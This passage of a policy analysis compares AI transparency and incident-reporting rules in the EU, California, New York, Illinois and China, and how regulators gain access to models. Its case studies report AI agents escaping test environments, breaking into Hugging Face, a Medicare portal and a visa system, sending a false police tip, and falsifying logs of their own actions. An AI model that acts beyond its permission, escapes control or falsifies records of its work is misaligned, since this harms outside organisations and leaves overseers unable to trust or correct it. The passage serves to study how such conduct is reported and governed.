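The summaries so far are poor. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades them for transparency and usefulness. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty, reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the Commission explicitly asks for them in its template. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, they had used. A newspaper publisher therefore can't tell whether its articles are in the training data, which is probably the main thing it wants to know.

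AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, later counted 80 summaries and 46 models that still lacked one. Enforcement seems to have helped. In August the group could find only one Chinese provider's summary, and the list now includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. Some of the increase may reflect better searching, because many summaries are hard to find. Small developers of open models, such as France's Pleias, got the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

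California has its own training-data law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53, hoped AB 2013 would provide some of the openness that SB 53 lacks, according to the news site CalMatters. But PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions. The statute requires only a "high-level summary", so these filings may well comply.

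### Labels on AI-generated material

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use these systems must visibly disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*. The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

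Signatories to a voluntary code mark AI-generated content with both digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August. Under the European Commission's guidance, companies that don't sign have to show national authorities another way of complying.

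Watermarking text is harder than watermarking a picture because text offers nowhere to hide a mark. The usual method slightly shifts the model's choices among likely words, and a detector then looks for the resulting statistical pattern. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would do something like this. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) that the mark indicates how likely it is that Claude helped write a text but can't be traced to a person or a chat. Critics complained that it would make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

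China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further than Article 50. Providers must put visible or audible labels on synthetic content that could mislead the public, and write a hidden label into the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number. Platforms, which have no such duty under Article 50, must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

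These are real obligations, but they only require disclosure of where content came from. A model's output can be labelled correctly even if nobody has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

### What customers and regulators receive

A company that builds a medical tool on someone else's model can't manage the tool's risks without knowing what the model does badly. Article 53 therefore requires providers to give such companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, including a general description of the model, its acceptable uses, its architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so on paper business customers are entitled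 to more information than the public. But the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets, which a reluctant developer could cite to withhold details. Customers who think they have received too little can complain to the AI Office. Under SB 53, they are entitled only to the public report.

The AI Office can request the most information about a model. Providers must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Office on request. National authorities can ask the Office to obtain it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The documentation includes training compute, which neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish.

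The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Confidentiality rules apply to the answers.

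SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable right to request a model's documentation. The state receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, and both are confidential.

### One model's disclosures: Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, when the EU's and California's duties applied but New York's and Illinois's did not. It is the same model as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

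Outsiders can't be certain whether SB 53 required a transparency report for this model. Kaplan gave no figure for it when he disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's compute threshold. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) refers to the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53. That suggests Anthropic either considered the model covered or saw no point in relying on the exemption. The table assumes the law applied.

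| Information | Required or volunteered | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Required in California | Included in the system card and launch announcement |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Summary required in California | Judgments on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment |
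| Involvement of outside evaluators | Summary required in California | External testing by METR |
| Training content | Summary required in the EU; high-level summary required in California under AB 2013 | EU summary, graded C for transparency and D+ for usefulness by AIAL |
| Machine-readable marks on output | Required in the EU | Watermarking announced in August for future Claude models |
| Comparisons with earlier models on named cybersecurity tests | Mostly volunteered | Results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and others |
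| Bias, users' wellbeing and how often safeguards block harmless requests | Volunteered | Included in the system card |

The card is more than 200 pages long, and a company could probably satisfy California's SB 53 with a small fraction of that. The law doesn't specify how long or detailed a "summary" must be, so the line between required and voluntary disclosure is unclear. If the model was below the compute threshold, Anthropic volunteered everything in the card about catastrophic risk. The card for its successor, Fable 5.2, also assesses the model's own welfare, as Mowshowitz describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither law requires a welfare assessment.

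The required part still contains the most important findings. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

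### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially untrue or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose, or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their safety framework. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. Only large developers face a civil penalty under SB 53 for breaking it.

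Suppose a company's framework commits it to a trial with human volunteers before every release. If the company skips the trial and publishes a card stating that it followed the framework, the Attorney General could sue over both the broken commitment and the false statement. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns developers that misleading disclosures can now bring civil liability.

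A statement is exempt from the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also makes general judgments hard to challenge. Proving that a company never ran a test is fairly straightforward, but it would be much harder to show that its executives had no reasonable basis for calling a risk "low". The ban therefore constrains factual claims more than reassuring opinions.

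SB 53's rule against misleading statements might also encourage companies to say less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that silence is the safest way to avoid a misleading statement. Another replied that large developers can't avoid the subject because the law already requires them to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The first answered that the incentive remains for podcasts and blog posts, which are voluntary. That seems right, although the good-faith exception should make the incentive weak for a company that means what it says.

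Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, but the Act has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

### What redaction removes

SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance. ZwillGen advises companies not to redact so much that the disclosure loses its value, but a developer may rarely need to redact a transparency report, because the law requires summaries and a company can leave a detail out of a summary without explaining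 why.

In a voluntary assessment, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, on terms that let the company redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

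In the EU, trade secrets limit what customers receive, but the AI Office can obtain them and must keep them confidential. This is better than California's arrangement for checking a developer's claims, provided the AI Office requests the information.

### How far transparency has become law

Governments have arguably turned transparency into law more fully than safety. EU and American laws leave each developer to define acceptable safety risk, whereas legislators themselves listed what transparency documents must contain. California's law establishes who must write the report, when it is due, that it must be made public and what the penalty is, at least for large developers. China and the EU also have binding labelling rules.

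But most of these duties concern whether a document exists, much more than whether it is good. The AIAL grades show how little a company can put in one. Even detailed system cards are hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, raised verifiability as a problem with several of the strongest benchmark results. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's decisions are mostly good, complains that the Fable 5.2 card doesn't make clear what biology result would have triggered the next threshold. Transparency in the national strategies is also broader than these duties. The OECD's principle covers explainability and the ability to challenge an AI system's output, and a transparency report helps with neither.

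Disclosing a danger does not oblige a company to do anything about it. When Anthropic moved misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", SB 53 attached no consequence to the change. If Anthropic had written "high", the transparency rules would still have allowed the release, and an accurate report would have been the company's best defence against a charge of misleading the public. Customers, journalists or legislators might have reacted, but a legal duty to hold the model back could have come only from Anthropic's own framework or, in the EU, from Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks whether or not they have told the public about them.

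## Accountability: duties to report incidents

A transparency report describes a model at the time of its release. Under the OECD's accountability principle, developers should also have to answer for what the model does wrong afterwards. Often only the company knows that an incident has happened, so California, New York, Illinois, the EU and China all require companies to report certain incidents.

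In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during testing. These incidents were the first real test of the reporting rules, and few clearly had to be reported.

### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but will define the term essentially as California does, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The Code of Practice's deadlines in the table come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

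| Rule | Triggering event | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Only through anonymous annual totals, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer need not publish its report |
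| Illinois Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Developer need not publish its report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Provider need not publish its report |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as Article 55 | Provider need not publish its report |
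| China's generative AI measures | Provider finds illegal content | No fixed number of days | Relevant authorities | No general duty to announce it |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Relatively serious network incident | 4 hours for most operators | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | No general duty to announce it |

The Code sets its shortest deadline, two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach is more likely to be still spreading when the report arrives, which may be why its deadline is shorter than the one for a death.

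The Code also calls for much more information than California does, where a developer fills in a short form and may choose whether to send anything further. A signatory's initial report covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the company's response. The signatory then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Its final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

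China has no incident rule designed for frontier models. Article 14 of its 2023 generative AI measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Separate rules from the Cyberspace Administration, in force since November 2025, cover cybersecurity incidents, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. Their four-hour deadline is much shorter than any in the EU or the American states. Because the 2023 measures deal with prohibited content and the cybersecurity rules deal with damaged networks, a model that deceived its developer during testing would not obviously trigger either.

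### California's definition

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four limbs. In the text reproduced by AGORA, they are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
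- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" it is under, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the Act, stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone is killed or injured. A catastrophic risk is reportable only if it causes actual harm, which LawAI, a legal research institute, interprets as physical harm on the scale set in the Act's definition of that risk. But the Act defines property to include intangible property, so an enormous financial loss might be enough. Only deception is reportable without harm, and that depends on a difficult judgment about how much the catastrophic risk has increased.

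If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model, the developer might not have to report the theft to California until someone used the weights to injure people. The EU's Code gives the theft of model weights as an example of a breach that signatories must report within five days.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger likewise applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and seemed likely to kill someone tomorrow, the developer would not have to report the escape as a loss of control, because it had not yet injured anyone. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the definition describes.

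### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when the models got out of the test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the EU's AI Office, but it is less clear what the law required it to do.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. No deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses were known, so deception was the only remaining ground for requiring a report.

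There was a fair argument that the incident was reportable as deception of the developer. Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI. The company was testing for hacking skills, so the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception arguably didn't apply. But OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably deny that the incident demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the Act provides no way to measure such an increase. LawAI also points out that public data doesn't establish whether the internal model mainly responsible exceeded California's compute threshold. If it didn't, the state's mandatory reporting duty didn't cover that model.

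Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the narrower law a mistake. He had previously written SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Neither New York's nor Illinois's law was in force in July. Even if they had been, the event probably would not have met their shared definition, the same result as in California, and so would not have triggered the 72-hour deadline.

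The case for a duty to report was much stronger in the EU. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, the products people use, and never adapted it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, think only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face breach. Even that is doubtful, because "property" seems to mean physical objects.

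The European Commission's guidelines offer a way around the problem by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. The guidelines' examples include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer from this example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. They regard this breach as serious partly because the models defeated controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and because about 700 agents took part in the attack.

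Their interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, which is to tell regulators when a systemic risk starts to become real. The Code already requires signatories to assess the risk that their models will carry out cyberattacks, so it would be strange if an actual attack were not worth reporting. But neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could rely on the literal definition.

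OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not cover the model mainly responsible. That model was an internal one that the company says it never intended to release, and the Act's duties generally depend on a model being on the EU market. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were also involved, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Because the definition includes indirect causes, Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the reporting duty, including what the internal model did.

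If the internal model alone had taken part, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it had no duty to report to the AI Office. Recital 115 in the Act's preamble gives some support to the opposite view, because it refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that the company never intends to sell.

OpenAI seems to have interpreted the duty narrowly in other cases. Bastians and Herbosch report that in May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless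 tasks and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws. The company also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

**China.** A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position would probably have had no duty to report the incident under the generative AI measures, because it didn't involve illegal content. The cybersecurity rules are aimed mainly at the operator whose own network is damaged. A Chinese platform that suffered serious enough damage could have had four hours to report the attack, while the company whose models carried it out might not have had to report it at all.

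### Medicare and the visa forms

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing an internal investigation.

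A month is about twice the time California allows for reporting, but that deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and nothing suggests that the breach injured anyone. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach.

Even a prompt report to either regulator might not have helped Australia much. Outside emergencies, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the organisation its model has broken into or that organisation's government. Article 55 requires reports only to European authorities. Laws on personal data breaches fill part of this gap, but most of the attacks reported so far did not expose personal data.

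*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder case. Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the matter itself in October.

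None of the rules in the table clearly required that report. The harm was trivial, and the model hadn't hacked anything. But a regulator would have good reason to want it, because a model that mistakes a live system for a practice one could do real damage if the system handled payments or prescriptions.

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of that time passed before the company knew what had happened. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, its 15-day reporting period would have started only in late September.

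### The White House's demand

The visa forms prompted a federal response. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

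The task force said disclosure was a national security obligation and not voluntary. But its statement contained no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The demand appears to have no legal basis. In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no federal requirement for AI companies to report dangerous model behaviour whenever they discover it, and a task force can't create one with a press statement. A president could try to impose one under the Defense Production Act, as President Biden did in 2023. Without such a measure, the demand sets out who should do what, with a loose deadline, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

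Developers may well report incidents without asking which statute requires it, because the federal government is a large customer and can hurt them in other ways. In March, for example, the Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a contract dispute over how the military could use Claude. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing and won a related case in another court.

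Existing federal law covers some incidents indirectly. A publicly listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule could matter more to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers from consumers. But Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming model behaviour in testing that caused no data breach, consumer harm or loss to investors.

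The administration has since started to build a reporting system. At its first formal meeting, the task force told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

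That guidance has a better definition than any of the American statutes. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event counts as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify as a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa forms case looks much like one.

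The broadest American definition of an incident is in guidance that no company has to follow. California could designate that guidance under SB 53 as an alternative to its own reporting rules, but developers would have to opt in, and few would, because they would then have to report a broader range of incidents.

### Proposed repairs

The public learned of most of the 2026 incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, cites this as evidence of important gaps in the reporting rules. Its recommendations include reporting near misses and incidents during training and internal use, preserving evidence, investigating serious cases independently and protecting companies that report early.

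A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If an agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it reaches another company, the safeguards have failed in almost the same way as in the Hugging Face breach. Requiring reports only after harm occurs would waste that warning. Bastians and Herbosch would require a report at least when a near miss reveals a material increase in the risk a model poses.

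The proposal is strong in principle, but near misses would be hard to define. An AI agent may attempt blocked actions hundreds of times a day, and most of those attempts show only that the access controls work. The federal guidance helps by limiting near misses to events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, but two companies could still count them very differently.

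The state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) identifies this as the laws' central weakness. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that after the Hugging Face breach, 15 state attorneys general had to write to OpenAI asking it to preserve its records. Otherwise, OpenAI might have deleted its logs on its normal schedule before anyone obtained a court order.

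LawAI recommends that California make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The EU's Code already requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least that long. GovAI also recommends that legislators specify which data to preserve and require more reliable ways of attributing an action to a particular agent. Requiring developers to keep logs isn't enough, because the logs can be false, as they were when the agents falsified their own records. The federal guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with.

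Of all the repairs, requiring companies to keep records for five years has the strongest case. Nobody has to decide how serious an event was, and investigators would have the material they need if it turned out to be worse than it first looked. The main cost is storage. A company could also reasonably object to keeping customers' private conversations that long, but a law could limit the duty to records connected with an incident.

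OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says that voluntary investigations like this one have produced concrete safety lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A company that decides what an investigator can access can, intentionally or not, keep the most embarrassing subjects out of the investigation.

LawAI therefore wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish what it finds. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can already investigate under general powers, and used them to serve a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. Alabama's Attorney General had done the same in August. But both states acted on an incident that OpenAI had already made public. The proposed powers would be of little use for incidents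 the office never learns about, so this reform depends on a better trigger for reporting.

A **safe harbour** protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. Companies have reason to want this protection because a candid incident report may record what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards they had neglected. Hoefer notes that a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would look for exactly this information. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argued that protection from liability would make developers less reluctant to share it.

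Aviation has schemes that protect people from sanctions when they report incidents. The EU's current rule is weaker. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still face penalties for the incident itself. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

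A full safe harbour would be risky because a company could recklessly release a model, report the damage the next day and escape liability, leaving victims to bear the losses. A narrower version would stop regulators from penalising a developer for late or imperfect safeguards revealed by its own report. Victims could still sue, and the protection would not cover deliberate or repeated failures. GovAI recommends only pilot schemes, which seems right because nobody yet knows how much more companies would report if they had this protection.

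Incident reports would also be more useful if other developers could learn from them. SB 53 lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't authorise sharing it with a competitor that may have the same flaw. LawAI proposes confidentially alerting developers exposed to the same flaw. GovAI would require developers to plan repairs and have someone check that the repairs were made.

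California may adopt some of these ideas. Governor Newsom's September order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites AI agents' attempts to defeat their developers' security measures. It calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI. OpenAI has itself asked for a stronger SB 53.

### The case for narrow triggers

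A developer that faces a penalty of up to $1 million and a deadline of a few days needs to know quickly whether an event must be reported. The EU's wider definition has made this difficult. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised the resulting confusion.

A broad duty could also produce more reports than officials can review. According to one account that Dempsey cites, frontier models have misbehaved in similar ways in tens of thousands of incidents. If each incident required its own report, a small state office might overlook the few that mattered, and engineers would spend time describing minor faults instead of fixing serious ones. The reports would also describe weaknesses in the companies' security, so a large government archive of them would attract hackers.

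Some critics go further and argue that the evidence of danger is too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards might stifle innovation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded this argument when the legislature considered SB 53. It is a poor reason to avoid incident reports, since they are one of the easiest ways to get better evidence. The events of 2026 have further weakened the argument.

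Clarity and volume are more serious concerns, but neither justifies California's current definition. It is narrow because it covers most incidents only after someone has been injured, and the one trigger that applies earlier is unclear. LawAI would replace it mainly with a list of observable events, such as unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, or an autonomous cyberattack. An engineer can usually tell whether an agent has left its test environment, but experts might disagree for months about whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". The list would therefore cover more incidents and leave less room for argument.

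The volume of reports is easier to manage if urgent and routine cases go through different channels. A 72-hour deadline makes sense when a model has affected someone outside the company or an intruder has stolen its weights. Developers could report near misses in regular summaries, grouped by type, so officials could see whether a particular safeguard kept failing. The EU's Code partly allows this by letting signatories group similar incidents if they meet the earliest deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries, likewise treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of one system.

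Even with a better trigger, a company can't report incidents it fails to notice, as happened for two months with the Philadelphia tip. LawAI recommends requiring companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures. This would work best for models that run on the developer's own computers, because developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens after someone downloads a copy. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that put a model to use, including many businesses that the frontier laws don't currently cover.

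## Accountability: audits, inspections and access to models

Developers write their own safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. An outsider who wants to check them needs to see internal records, talk to staff or test the model. The EU and South Korea have given regulators a legal right to some of that access, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor. The frontier AI laws of California and New York do not give anyone a comparable right, although a state attorney general can use general powers to subpoena a company, as California's attorney general did with OpenAI.

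| Who checks | What they can see | Right to test the model? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, under Article 91 | Documents and written answers | No | August 2026 |
| AI Office, under Article 92 | The model itself | Yes | August 2026 |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Company records and premises | Unclear | January 2026 |
| Outside auditor in Illinois | Internal documents, including unredacted versions | Not mentioned in the Act | From January 2028 |
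| Verification organisations in California | Whatever the company agrees to show | Only if the company agrees | Criteria due by January 2028 |

### Requests and evaluations in the EU

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, to request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the information it has collected isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. For these evaluations, the Office can request access through an API, the interface that lets software send queries to a model, or through other technical means, including source code.

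The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, which came into force on 10 August 2026. The rules cover how a provider must grant technical access, how the Commission selects the experts and how a provider can respond to preliminary findings.

Before 2 August, the Office could only engage informally with providers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The EU tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. A provider that refused today would risk a fine even if its model were safe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", as is refusing an information request.

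The Office still prefers to talk with providers. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with them a "first tool of choice" and planned to continue or intensify them after August. The dialogues are a sensible way for a small office to get answers quickly, but the public can't tell what the Office asked for or whether the provider agreed to it.

### The first requests

On 24 August, the AI Office sent formal requests titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that they were less simple than the title suggests. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, but it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

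Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the questions to Euractiv. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers received no request because the Office had already been in close contact with them.

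The Commission separately asked more than 30 developers how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the developer if it ignores that one too.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the incidents as the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

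On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests, because the Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the Office could inspect a model that customers use but not the experiment in which a more powerful one escaped. The argument is weaker for models that a company later releases, because the Commission's guidelines apply the duties to a released model's whole life, including development. Models that will be released are also hard to separate in practice from those that won't, because a company may well test both in the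 same environment.

Neither Constantin nor Mätzler mentions an evaluation under Article 92, so the Office may not yet have forced any company to let it test a model.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier that year, Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, presumably including most of that unit. The chairs of the Code of Practice's safety chapter had asked for 100.

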